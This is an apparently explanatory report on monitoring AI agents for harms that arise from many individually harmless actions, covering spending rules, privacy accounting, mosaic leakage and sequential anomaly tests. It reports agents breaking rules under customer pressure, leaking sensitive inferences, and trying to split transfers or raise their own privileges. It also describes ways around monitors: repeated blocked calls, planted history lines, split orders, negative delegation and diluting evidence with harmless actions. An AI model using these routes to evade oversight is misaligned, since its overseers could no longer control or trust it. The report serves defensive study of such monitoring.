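| AgentLTL | Cite a source after every search | Developers | Before each call, or after the run |
| Sapien | Send a refund only to someone listed in last week's transactions | A language model, for each task | Before each call |
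| MonPoly, in the replay study | Adjust a device at most twice in six hours | The researchers | After the run |

AGENT-C can also look up facts that are missing from the agent's history. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. The agent's instructions allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send the money to PayPal. AGENT-C looked up how the customer had paid and blocked the refund.

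Across simulated shop and airline tasks, AGENT-C raised conformance with the rules from 77.4 to 100 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 percent for GPT-5. The software guarantees conformance to the rules it receives, so its effect on the agents' work is more informative than the perfect scores. The share of tasks completed within the rules rose from 71.8 to 75.2 percent for Claude and from 66.1 to 70.6 percent for GPT-5. Some of that gain is automatic, since a task finished by breaking a rule didn't count, but the checks didn't stop the agents from doing their jobs.

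Newer models can still break such rules when a customer pressures them. Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, tested an airline's rule that the agent must get an explicit "yes" before changing a booking. Simulated customers at first refused to say it and told the agent to "just do it and stop asking". An ordinary agent running on Claude Haiku 5.5 made unconfirmed changes in 29 of 128 runs. Concordat, which withholds the booking-change tools until the customer has said yes, reduced this to zero. With cooperative customers, neither agent broke the rule. In one set of runs, the ordinary agent broke the rule in 13 tasks, but the benchmark still gave full marks on 8 of them because the booking ended up as expected.

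How a monitor responds to a violation also affects the result. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on artificial procedures built from simple arithmetic tools. Blocking a call with a warning improved compliance for five of the seven. A stricter setting, which ended the run after repeated violations, was the worst option for four of the seven because the agents had no chance to recover. In the lenient setting, the monitor let a blocked call through if the agent repeated it exactly. The agents rarely did so, but a purchasing agent under such a monitor could place any blocked order by repeating the call.

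Tiffany and colleagues evaluated Sapien by assuming that an attacker fully controlled the agent, then checking whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would carry out the attack. The policies ruled out 93 to 95 percent of attacks in AgentDojo and 62 to 85 percent in Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks. A simple list of permitted tools ruled out about half as many attacks in Toolathlon. The agents' success rate on ordinary tasks stayed within a few percent of the rate for unrestricted agents.

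Sapien would do little to prevent the server purchase, though, because it keeps the agent to the user's request and doesn't check the request itself. If the team asks for $24,000 of servers, six orders for servers match the request. Tiffany and colleagues leave human approval of high-stakes actions to a separate check. Each Sapien policy also covers only one task, so if the orders came from six tasks, no single policy would cover them all.

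### What the logs leave out

Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before one type of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, making a payment, sending data out, or changing a setting. When they replayed published records of earlier experiments, the rules flagged 71.8 percent of the 483 attacks in STAC, a benchmark in which a series of harmless-looking calls leads up to a harmful one. The rules also flagged 70.1 percent of the successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o, but they flagged 29.3 percent of its harmless runs as well. At the AgentDojo rates, if 20 runs in 1,000 were harmful, the rules would raise about 14 real alarms and 287 false ones.

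On AgentDojo, these rules couldn't depend on an agent's past actions as intended, because the user gives only one instruction and nobody can approve an action after that. A rule that flags payments without approval therefore flags every payment. On the banking tasks, the rules caught 97.4 percent of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2 percent of harmless runs. Neither AgentDojo nor STAC records the time of each action, so researchers can't use them to test a rule with a 30-day window.

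Benchmarks could record approvals if their designers gave users a chance to respond. In 52.5 percent of 1,980 recorded runs of τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, the user gave explicit permission before the agent changed anything. In STAC, an approval came before the harmful step in only 3 of 483 cases. But τ-bench contains no labelled attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many attacks a rule would catch.

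Kekatos and colleagues propose that every log entry have twelve fields: the time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval number, session number, state before, state after, and how far the source can be trusted. None of these fields records the action's purpose, which a rule about related purchases would need.

Some of the banking records contained enough history for a more precise rule, which flags a payment only if the payee doesn't appear in the account's earlier transactions. Switching from flagging every payment to this rule reduced the number of harmless GPT-4o runs flagged from 11 to 6 out of 25, but it also reduced detection of successful attacks from 79.2 to 70.0 percent.

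An attacker may be able to write to the history such a rule relies on. The researchers added one line to the records, formatted like an earlier transaction and naming the attacker's account. The monitor then accepted 94 percent of the runs it had previously flagged. They fixed this by making the monitor trust a payee only if the name came from a lookup the agent had made. After that, the planted line never worked, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. An attacker who controls the account system itself could still defeat the rule.

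### Applying a rule to the six orders

A rule for the purchasing agent could read: an order may go ahead only if all orders for the same need in the last 30 days, including this one, total at most $5,000, or if a manager has approved at least that total for that need in the same period. In a temporal logic similar to the one MonPoly uses, this is:

□ ∀i, n, a, t. [ order(i, n, a) ∧ t = SUM(b; ◆₃₀ order(j, n, b)) ∧ t > 5000 → ∃m. (m ≥ t ∧ ◆₃₀ approved(n, m)) ]

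The box means "at every point in the record", and ◆₃₀ means "now or at some point in the last 30 days". The expression order(i, n, a) stands for order number i, for need n, at a price of a dollars. SUM adds up the prices, b, of all orders for that need to give the total, t. The part after the arrow requires an approval for some amount m that covers t.

The table applies the rule to the six $4,000 orders, assuming that the agent alternates between vendors A and B and that no manager has approved anything. Orders the monitor holds don't count toward later totals. The last two columns show what would happen if the company grouped the orders by vendor.

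| Order | Day | Vendor | Total for the need | Decision | Total for the vendor | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | $4,000 | Allow | $4,000 | Allow |
| 2 | 1 | B | $8,000 | Hold | $4,000 | Allow |
| 3 | 2 | A | $8,000 | Hold | $8,000 | Hold |
| 4 | 2 | B | $8,000 | Hold | $8,000 | Hold |
| 5 | 3 | A | $8,000 | Hold | $8,000 | Hold |
| 6 | 3 | B | $8,000 | Hold | $8,000 | Hold |

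With six vendors, a rule that groups orders by vendor would allow all six orders. If the monitor holds the second order and a manager then approves $24,000 for the servers, the remaining orders can all go ahead. The approval has to include an amount, because otherwise approving one $6,000 server would approve any number of them.

The formula needs the order numbers because this kind of logic works with sets of facts. Without them, two orders for the same need at the same price would count as one fact. The total would stay at $4,000 through all six orders, and the monitor would allow every one.

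### Budgets as running totals

A company that only wants to cap an agent's spending can keep a running total, much as banks total a customer's cash for the day, without deciding which orders belong together. In Wu and colleagues' system, the total starts at zero, each transfer adds to it, and the monitor refuses any transfer that would take it over the limit. However capable the agent is, the total can never exceed the limit as long as every transfer goes through the monitor and the agent can't change the total or the limit.

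Wu and colleagues tested the system on 90 cases. In 30, they told an agent to push its total transfers toward 600 despite a daily limit of 500, and suggested splitting the money. In one recorded run, the agent transferred 350 and then tried to transfer 250, which the monitor blocked because it would have brought the total to 600. In another 30 cases, the agent was meant to try changing the limit or raising its own privileges. The last 30 were legitimate payments.

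For the five models that produced valid runs, a check on the running total blocked all the attacks and none of the legitimate payments. A check on single transfers blocked half of the attacks for four of the models and 98.3 percent for the fifth. A language model judging the transfers blocked between 43.3 and 100 percent of the attacks, depending on the model. These results combine the splitting cases with the attempts to change the rules, so they don't show how many splits each method caught.

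The perfect score is also less impressive because the agent could transfer money in only one way, from one budget with one limit, so the monitor didn't need a way to identify which transfers to count together. Wu and colleagues used a theorem prover to check each transfer, but a simple counter would also have stopped the split transfers. The test does show that adding up transfers is fast. The prover took 0.44 milliseconds on average, while the language model took about 15 seconds per decision.

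A running total can still fail if two requests arrive at once. Suppose $5,000 remains and an agent submits two $3,000 orders at the same moment. If the monitor checks both before recording either, both pass. *AESP* (Wang, 2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, avoids this by checking the budget and reserving the money in a single step. But the protocol keeps a separate total for each currency or other asset and never converts between them. An agent with limits in two currencies could therefore split a purchase between them and spend up to both limits.

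### When an agent delegates

Agents can also pass work to other agents. A purchasing agent could get around its $5,000 limit if every helper it created received a new allowance.

Concordat prevents this by dividing the allowance. If an agent with $5,000 gives a helper $2,000, it has $3,000 left, so the total is unchanged. A helper can't have an unlimited budget if the agent that created it has a limited one. An early version of the software accepted negative amounts, so an agent with $5,000 could have raised its own allowance to $6,000 by giving a helper minus $1,000. Sikaroudi fixed this in the next version.

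Dividing the allowance can leave money unused. If the helper spends only $500, no other agent can spend the remaining $1,500 unless the software returns it. *AESP* sets a helper's limits within its parent's remaining budget and also charges the helper's spending to the parent, so an agent and all its descendants share one limit. The protocol doesn't detect collusion between a buyer's agent and a seller's agent. There are no published test results on splitting for either budget system. Sikaroudi's experiments covered the confirmation rule, and Wang describes how to evaluate *AESP* but reports no results.

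Delegation can also get around a rule about information. If a helper reads a confidential file and reports its contents to the agent that sent it, that agent learns them even though its own record doesn't show that it read the file. Kaptein and colleagues suggest that the delegating agent should inherit at least the highest sensitivity level of anything its helper read, and any Chinese Wall restrictions that apply to the helper. They leave open what else it should inherit. Money is easier to pass between agents because it can be divided and added up. Privacy budgets for released information are appealing for the same reason.

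### What these rules depend on

Someone has to foresee a forbidden outcome to write a rule against it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their proof excludes only violations of the written rules, and other harm remains possible. The purchasing rule covers orders, so an agent that rented the servers on a monthly contract might never trigger it. Of the 483 STAC attacks, 136 escaped the five general rules because they ended in a type of action those rules didn't cover, such as editing a spam filter.

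Kaptein and colleagues also assume that agents don't plan their actions to evade the monitor. They consider this assumption reasonable for the agents of early 2026 but fragile. An agent with a long memory that could see its own scores might learn to choose steps that each score low but together produce a forbidden result. They suggest simulating what the agent might do next before allowing each step. A rule about a total is harder to evade this way, because splitting a purchase into smaller orders doesn't change the sum.

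The record must also be complete. An agent that can run code might place several orders from one script, and a monitor could record the script as a single step. The company can require every order to go through a tool that the monitor controls, or run the agent's code in an environment that reports each outside action separately.

The purchasing rule depends most on n, the label for the need. If the agent writes the label, it might put "database upgrade" on one order and "test environment" on the next, perhaps in good faith. The company could instead take the label from the team's original request, much as Kekatos and colleagues trusted only payees returned by a lookup. But a team that wants to avoid an approval could submit six differently worded requests. The monitor would then have to recognise that they all describe the same set of servers, which the formula can't do.

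## Information released in harmless pieces

Sometimes the forbidden outcome is that a person learns something. A company might let an agent answer questions about its payroll as long as nobody learns an individual's salary, or answer science questions as long as nobody learns how to build a weapon. In both cases, answers that are each harmless can together reveal the forbidden information. A spending budget works because dollars add up, and statisticians have found a way to add up information too, but it works only for some kinds of secrets.

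### Two totals and one salary

Suppose a payroll agent may report totals only for groups of at least four people. One team has five members:

| Employee | Joined | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Hana | 2019 | $62,000 |
| Ivan | 2021 | $71,000 |
| Jo | 2023 | $58,000 |
| Kofi | 2026 | $94,000 |
| Lena | 2020 | $65,000 |

An analyst asks for the team's total pay, which is $350,000, and then for the total pay of everyone on the team who joined before 2026, which is $256,000. Both groups meet the minimum size for releasing a total, but the $94,000 difference is the salary of Kofi, the only member who has joined since. Raising the minimum wouldn't help, because in a company of 1,000 people an analyst could subtract the total for 999 of them from the total for everyone.

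*Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) describes another defence, query auditing, in which the database's curator checks whether an answer might disclose something before giving it. An auditor that remembers earlier answers would refuse to give the second total. This is a kind of aggregate monitor, but researchers gave up on it as a general solution.

One problem is that a refusal can reveal the secret. Suppose the analyst asks for the highest salary on the whole team, and the agent answers $94,000. The analyst then asks for the highest salary on the team without Kofi. The answer would be $71,000, which would show that Kofi earns $94,000, so the auditor refuses. But the auditor could have answered safely if someone else also earned $94,000, so the analyst can work out Kofi's salary from the refusal. An auditor can avoid this by refusing every question whose answer would reveal a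 secret under some possible set of salaries, but it would then refuse many harmless questions.

The auditor also doesn't know what people have learned elsewhere. If four members of a five-person team tell each other their salaries, they can use the team total to work out the fifth. Two analysts could each request one total and share the results. For some kinds of question, checking whether a long list of past answers reveals someone's record takes more computing than is practical.

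In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed that an attacker can reconstruct most of a database from enough sufficiently accurate answers, so the problem is not limited to a few badly chosen questions. A safe database therefore has to limit either the number of answers or their accuracy.

### Differential privacy as an account of leakage

Random noise makes answers less accurate, but someone who repeats a question can average the noise away. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, deals with this by measuring how much each answer could reveal about one person and adding up the amounts.

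A method M of answering questions is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible answers:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so changing Kofi's record can make any answer at most 10.5 percent more likely. The usual method for numerical answers is to add random noise. The noise's average size is the largest change one record could cause, divided by ε. One record changes a count by at most 1, so at ε = 0.1 a count of employees who earn over $90,000 is off by 10 on average.

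Suppose an analyst asks 100 questions at ε = 0.1 each. Basic composition adds the losses, for a total of kε = 100 × 0.1 = 10. Advanced composition usually gives a lower total for a long series of questions, in exchange for a small probability δ that the loss is higher:

ε_total = ε × √(2k × ln(1/δ)) + kε × (e^ε − 1)

If δ is one in a million, this is 5.26 + 1.05, or about 6.3. The total is lower because the noise in some answers points away from the truth and offsets what other answers reveal. With 34 or fewer questions at this ε, the basic bound is lower.

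Suppose someone who knows everyone else's pay thinks there is a 1 percent chance that Kofi earns more than $90,000. For each total, the table shows how confident that person could become in the worst case.

| Answers received | Total ε | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 100, advanced bound | 6.3 | 85% |
| 100, basic bound | 10 | 99.6% |

The guarantee is therefore weak after 100 answers, even though each answer was well protected. An analyst who asked for the same count 100 times could average the answers and reduce the typical error from 10 to about 1.

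Unlike auditing, this account does not depend on what the analyst already knows or why they are asking. If every question uses the same fixed amount of the budget, a refusal reveals nothing, because it depends only on how many questions came before. But analysts who share answers with each other have to share one budget.

Differential privacy makes answers less accurate. To keep the total ε at 1 over 100 questions, each question could use an ε of only 0.01 under the basic bound or about 0.018 under the advanced one, and counts would be off by an average of about 100 or 55, respectively. A company with 50,000 employees might accept that, but the answers would be useless for a team of five. Some leakage is also intended. *Differential Privacy* (2011) points out that a query that revealed nothing would not be useful. The method hides individuals but reveals facts about groups, so it won't protect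 the company's secret if the secret is that it pays a whole department badly.

Agents make it harder to track how much has been revealed because they send related values to different services. For example, a medical agent might send a patient's weight to one service and their body mass index, which depends on weight, to another. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding fresh noise to each value gives an attacker several independent clues to the same weight. The paper's system, RootGuard, adds noise to the weight once and computes everything else from the noisy value, so later requests reveal nothing more. In the paper's tests with fresh noise, the error in the attacker's reconstructed values fell from 21.8 percent with one request to 6.2 percent with 16. Under RootGuard, the error stayed the same as requests increased.

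RootGuard works only if the private values have already been identified, and it adds noise only to numbers within a known range. Anshumaan and colleagues assume that other software finds every sensitive item in the user's text without mistakes.

### Recombining a language model's answers

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that safety filters for language models have the same weakness as other single-action checks. A complex text consists of simpler parts that may each be acceptable, and a filter never checks those parts together if a user requests them in separate conversations. They call these requests "mosaic prompts", a name that recalls the mosaic theory in law.

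Recombining harmless answers is dangerous only when the answers add something to what the user knows. Taken literally, the argument would also apply to single letters, which no filter could ban, but Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that a user who could assemble a forbidden text from letters would already have to know the text. A monitor therefore needs some way to measure what the answers add to the user's knowledge.

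Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose such a measure. Let p₀ be the probability that an attacker gives to the correct answer to a forbidden question before talking to the model, and p₁ the probability afterwards. The leakage is:

p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

An attacker whose confidence rises from 10 to 90 percent gains about 1.98 by this measure, using natural logarithms. An attacker whose confidence rises from 0.1 to 0.9 percent also becomes nine times as confident, but gains only about 0.02 and still doesn't know the answer.

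They also prove that if each answer leaks at most L on average, then k answers leak at most kL plus a term for how the answers depend on each other. The extra term matters in the salary example because someone with both totals can work out Kofi's pay exactly, even though either total alone reveals little about it. Adding up the leakage of each answer would miss nearly all of the leakage from the pair.

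Glukhov and colleagues suggest enforcing a limit on leaked information by having the model randomly withhold some of its answers. Suppose one answer could leak up to 1 unit, and a company wants at most 0.5 units to leak over 10 answers. Even if the extra term is zero, each answer may leak only 0.05 units on average, so the model could answer only 5 percent of the requests covered by the rule. Honest users making those requests would also lose 95 percent of their answers. More selective methods may do better, but the researchers prove that any method with such a limit also restricts what honest users can learn when their questions are close to the forbidden ones.

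The researchers tested their measure on multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. In all four comparisons, attackers learned more from a series of innocuous-looking questions than from a standard jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get past a model's safety training. One of the four differences could easily have been chance, and the models date from 2024. The multiple-choice format is a bigger limitation for monitoring, because the researchers could measure the attacker's confidence in a known correct answer before and after the attack. This is rarely possible with an open-ended request.

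### A ledger for a six-digit code

When the secret is precise, a system can keep a running total of how much a language model leaks. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, in which a small model on a user's device reads a private document and writes the answer together with a larger cloud model that sees only the question. For each word, the system adds to the total according to how far the document shifts the choice away from what the cloud model's replies alone would suggest. When the total reaches its limit, the document stops influencing the answer.

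The ledger counts in nats, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. A random six-digit code contains about 13.8 nats. With a budget of 4 nats, the cloud provider's chance of guessing the code is at most 34 percent. Budgets add up across answers, and applying the paper's formula to several answers of 4 nats each gives these limits:

| Answers | Total budget | Highest chance of guessing the code |
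|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 nats | 34% |
| 2 | 8 nats | 63% |
| 3 | 12 nats | 89% |
| 4 | 16 nats | No limit |

These are worst cases. In the paper's tests, budgets of 4 and 16 nats both kept the code out of the answer entirely.

The ledger counts every use of the private document, whether or not it does any harm. Yuan and colleagues also tested maths problems in which only the device had access to the numbers. With no limit on leakage, the system raised a small model's accuracy from 41 to 83 percent, but the solutions used the real numbers, and the ledger recorded an average of 52 to 72 nats for each. With a limit of 16 nats or less, accuracy stayed close to the cloud model's accuracy without the numbers. A limit low enough to protect a code would therefore rule out most of the useful work.

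An account of released information also has to cover everything the agent sends. In a common design that the researchers tested for comparison, the six-digit code never appeared in an answer, but in 5 of 48 sessions all six digits reached the cloud in draft text that the cloud model then rejected. A monitor that read only the final answers would have missed these leaks.

### Leaks across cooperating agents

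Companies often divide information among agents, for example by giving one agent customer names, another purchases and a third insurance claims. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tests whether such agents can avoid jointly revealing a secret that none of them holds alone. In one example, a questioner combines the three kinds of information to infer that a named customer is secretly monitoring a possible heart problem.

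The researchers wrote 119 scenarios, with both harmful and harmless combinations of facts. An attacker running on Qwen3-32B questioned the agents one after another. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of harmful cases in which the attacker failed to learn the secret, and the second is the percentage of harmless cases in which the questioner got the right answer.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
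|---|---|---|---|
| Reason step by step | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| Also check a list of sensitive combinations and past queries | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Also estimate what the questioner knows and wants | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| Share histories, and let any agent veto an answer | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

With step-by-step reasoning alone, Qwen and Gemini showed no sign of distinguishing harmful combinations from harmless ones. Attackers got at least part of the secret about as often as honest questioners got their answers. Past queries helped GPT-5 considerably but hardly helped these two models. The weaker models improved when the researchers told them to work out what the questioner was trying to learn, but they then refused more harmless requests. Sharing histories avoided most of these extra refusals. Even so,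 on a stricter test that required the agents to protect the secret and also answer the matching harmless question, the best result was 61.8 percent.

Patil and colleagues gave the attacker a correct plan, so a real attacker would probably learn less than this one did. But about a third of harmless questioners failed under the weakest defence, so some of the attacker's failures were probably ordinary mistakes. Every defence except the simplest also received a list of the combinations to protect, which a company would have to write for itself.

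Limiting each agent's leakage separately doesn't solve the problem. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) studies chains of agents in which each has its own secret and passes its output to the next. If each agent's output reveals at most ε about its own secret, the final output of a chain of N agents can reveal at most (2^N − 1) × ε about all the secrets. For five agents that is 31ε, compared with 5ε if leakage simply added up. Measured leakage grew more slowly than this bound. In a medical test with LLaMA-7B, average leakage about doubled, from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five, while the bound grew tenfold.

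An agent can leak private information through its web searches, even if no attacker questions it. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 1,001 research tasks, most of which required both private company documents and web searches. Another model saw only the search queries and tried to infer what the documents said. When the agent was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, this model recovered at least part of a private fact in 34.0 percent of tasks. Training the agent only to do the tasks better raised this to 51.8 percent, partly because the agent searched more.

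The researchers then trained the agent with a penalty for each batch of queries that leaked something on its own or made the earlier queries more revealing. Leakage fell to 6.5 percent, and the agent solved almost as many tasks as after training for performance alone (58.1 versus 59.3 percent). It named the company in 16.8 percent of its queries, down from 42.9 percent before training. A stricter judge, Claude Opus 4.7, found leaks in 14.3 percent of a sample of tasks after this training, compared with 52.0 percent for the untrained agent.

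Sometimes the agent puts the pieces together itself. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to prepare an expense report. The agent finds a restaurant bill, a calendar entry for the lunch, a contact card showing that the guest recruits for a competitor, and a web search about non-compete clauses. It then tells the employee's manager that the employee may be looking for another job. Across 1,000 such tasks, six agents on average completed 98.0 percent and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6 percent. The researchers built every task to make such a disclosure possible, so the rate doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

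Some leaks happen within a few turns rather than building up gradually. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) followed 970 conversations among agents for up to 20 turns. Of the 311 first disclosures of a protected value, 188 came between the first and third turns and 69 between the tenth and twentieth. Agents were most likely to disclose something when another agent asked them to confirm it. A single-action check might catch many such requests, so a company should keep those checks even if it adds a leakage account.

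### What a leakage account requires

These methods work best when someone can name the secret and measure how much each answer reveals about it. A salary, a six-digit code and a lab result all meet these conditions. *MosaicLeaks* covers less clearly defined business facts, but it first needed a list of private questions and answers generated from the documents. A company could do the same for its most sensitive files, though the list would miss any secret nobody thought to include.

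Dangerous capabilities rarely meet either condition. There may be many ways to cause the same harm, so there is no single correct answer whose probability a monitor could track. The loss from each answer also depends on the user. An explanation that gives an expert nothing new might supply the one step a beginner lacks, and both could have found much of it in a textbook. If a company assumed the worst about every user, a strict limit would block most answers to honest questions on the same subject, as the withholding example shows.

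In *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in AI agents, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) recommend information-flow control, which labels data and restricts where labelled data may go. Of the protections they compare, it is the only one that covers both combined disclosures and leaks across sessions. Like the rule against emailing anyone outside the company after reading customer records, it doesn't require anyone to measure leakage. Anything an agent derives from a labelled file keeps the label, so the system may also block harmless summaries. And labels help only with data that the company has stored and labelled. What a model learned in training has no labels, so a monitor has to judge from a user's requests what the user is trying to learn.

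## Statistical detection of patterns in which no single action stands out

Unlike rules and leakage accounts, anomaly detection does not require anyone to name the forbidden outcomes in advance. A detector learns from past records what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it, including groups of actions that would go unnoticed individually.

### Three kinds of anomaly

Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009), in *Anomaly Detection*, divide anomalies into three kinds. A point anomaly is a single unusual record, such as a $24,000 order from an agent that normally spends less than $5,000. A contextual anomaly is a record that is unusual only in its circumstances. In their example, a shopper usually spends about $100 a week but spends $1,000 in Christmas week, so spending $1,000 in a week in July would be an anomaly. A collective anomaly is a group of related records that is unusual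 even though each record may be normal on its own. A memory overflow, a remote login and a file transfer may each be unremarkable in a computer's log, but together they can indicate a break-in.

The six server orders are a collective anomaly if the purchasing agent rarely buys several servers in one week. A company can sometimes turn such a group into a point anomaly by changing what each record covers. If each record is a week's spending on servers, $24,000 stands out by itself. But the company must choose beforehand to group orders by product and week.

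Chandola and colleagues left methods for collective anomalies out of their survey because those methods differ so much from the others. They also noted that most research had dealt with point anomalies, although the interesting cases in most applications were more complex.

### Learning the normal order of events

*A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) describes a way to look for break-ins by watching the order in which programs make system calls, which are requests to the operating system, such as to open or read a file. The researchers recorded which calls followed each other at short distances during normal use, and counted any pair the program had never produced before as a mismatch. In their example, a normal run has eight calls. Replacing the fourth with a call that also appears elsewhere in the run creates four new pairs out of a possible 18, a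 mismatch rate of 22 percent.

The researchers sent 112 test messages through sendmail, a mail program, which produced more than 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 different pairs of calls. They then attacked sendmail and a printing program, which had its own record of normal pairs. The table shows the mismatches within windows of six calls.

| Event | Mismatches | Share of possible mismatches |
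|---|---|---|
| Attack that adds text to a protected file | 95 | 4.1% |
| Attack through the error log (four runs) | 137 to 470 | 1.5 to 4.2% |
| Attack through a mail alias | 24 | 0.3% |
| Attack on the printing program | 12 | 1.4% |
| Harmless forwarding loop | 58 | 1.8% |

The method detected all four attacks, but any single threshold that caught them all would also flag the forwarding loop, an ordinary configuration mistake. The test also gives little evidence of how often the method would raise false alarms on new mail, because the researchers kept adding pairs from normal messages to the record until no mismatches remained.

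Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji (2008) reviewed the limitations of the approach in *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring*. Other researchers had made an attack of eight calls look normal by adding 128 calls that did nothing. The detector raised an alarm only after enough recent mismatches, so an attacker could also avoid an alarm by spreading the mismatches out. It also ignored the details of each call, such as which file a program opened. Normal behaviour differed between sites as well. Only 29 percent of the printing program's sequences at MIT also appeared in its record at the University of New Mexico.

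The method worked as well as it did because a program runs the same code each time. An agent may choose a different route for the same task, so the record of its normal behavior would be larger and less stable. Ignoring the details of each call would also hide a split purchase, because six orders for one need can involve the same sequence of tool calls as six unrelated orders.

### Adding up weak evidence

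Another approach is to count a feature that is only slightly more common in harmful activity. Suppose a feature appears in 10 percent of harmless actions and 15 percent of harmful ones. Flagging every action that has it gains only 5 percentage points, and by Hu and Wang's bound no detector that sees just this feature of one action can do better. Counting the feature over a longer record separates the two kinds of activity much more clearly:

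| Actions in the record | Alarm at | Harmless records flagged | Harmful records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 occurrence | 10% | 15% |
| 50 | 8 occurrences | 12% | 48% |
| 200 | 26 occurrences | 10% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 125 occurrences | 0.6% | 99% |

In 200 actions, the feature appears on average 20 times in a harmless record and 30 times in a harmful one, and either count typically varies by 4 or 5 due to chance. Quadrupling the number of actions quadruples the gap between the averages but only doubles this variation.

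These figures assume that the actions are independent. Suppose the agent works in batches of ten similar actions, and either all ten have the feature or none do. The 200 actions then provide only 20 independent observations. The same alarm at 26 occurrences would flag 32 percent of harmless records and 60 percent of harmful ones. Raising the threshold to 40 would reduce these rates to 13 and 35 percent.

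Even a weak correlation among all the actions greatly reduces the evidence a long record provides. If every pair of actions has a correlation of ρ, then n actions provide about as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.05, 200 actions are equivalent to about 18 independent ones, and no record is equivalent to more than 20, however long it is. Such correlation can arise when a team's habits make the feature more or less common throughout its records. Comparing the team with its own past removes some of it. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) discusses another remedy, which is to test for a change in how each measurement depends on the earlier ones. A company should in any case set the threshold using whole harmless records, because a calculation from single actions leaves out these correlations.

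The figures in the table also depend on the feature being more common throughout a harmful record. If only 40 of the 200 actions serve the harmful purpose, an alarm set at 26 occurrences catches about 21 percent of harmful records.

### Tests that run while the agent works

A monitor can weigh the evidence after each action and stop once it is strong enough either way, rather than wait for a fixed number of actions. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a method for this in the 1940s, called the sequential probability ratio test. The test keeps a running total, to which each action adds the logarithm of its probability in harmful activity divided by its probability in harmless activity. With the feature above, an action that has it adds ln(0.15/0.10) = 0.405 and an action without it adds ln(0.85/0.90) = −0.057, so one occurrence outweighs about seven absences.

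If α is the acceptable false positive rate and β the acceptable share of missed cases, the test raises an alarm at ln((1 − β)/α) and clears the record at ln(β/(1 − α)). For rates of 10 and 20 percent, the limits are 2.08 and −1.50. Under Wald's approximations, the test needs an average of about 110 actions to decide on a harmful record and 105 on a harmless one. A fixed-length test with the same error rates would need about 190.

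Wald's test suits a record that is either harmful or harmless from the start. An agent that behaves well for months and then changes may already have been cleared, or its good behaviour may have built up so much favourable evidence that the change takes a long time to show. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero:

S = max(0, previous S + score − k), with an alarm when S reaches h

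Here k is an allowance that each action's suspicion score must exceed to add anything, and h is the alarm threshold. With k = 0.2 and h = 1, a run of actions that each score 0.35 produces:

| Action | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| S | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.05 |

The alarm triggers at the seventh action, whereas a check that required a single action to score 0.8 would never trigger. If each server order scored 0.35, the running total would reach 0.90 after all six orders, just below the threshold h. Lowering h to 0.5 would trigger the alarm at the fourth order but also cause more false alarms.

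*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) explains that when the scores are the logarithms from Wald's test, S is the strongest total evidence from any starting point up to the present. The monitor can therefore detect a change in the agent's behaviour without being given the time it occurred. The method is also more sensitive to lasting changes than to brief spikes, which is why *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses it to find malicious text added to a prompt.

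An agent can dilute the evidence with harmless actions. If actions that score 0.35 alternate with actions that score 0.10, the alarm comes only at the 35th action. With two harmless actions after each suspicious one, S keeps returning to zero and the alarm never comes.

Fewer false alarms also mean a longer delay. For the feature that appears in 10 percent of harmless and 15 percent of harmful actions, standard approximations give these averages:

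| Harmless actions between false alarms | Harmful actions before an alarm |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 140 |
| 10,000 | 310 |
| 100,000 | 490 |

For any false alarm rate, there is a minimum detection delay, and the cumulative sum approaches it when false alarms are rare, as *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) notes. A better algorithm therefore can't shorten the delay much. To raise the alarm sooner, the monitor needs more informative measurements of each action.

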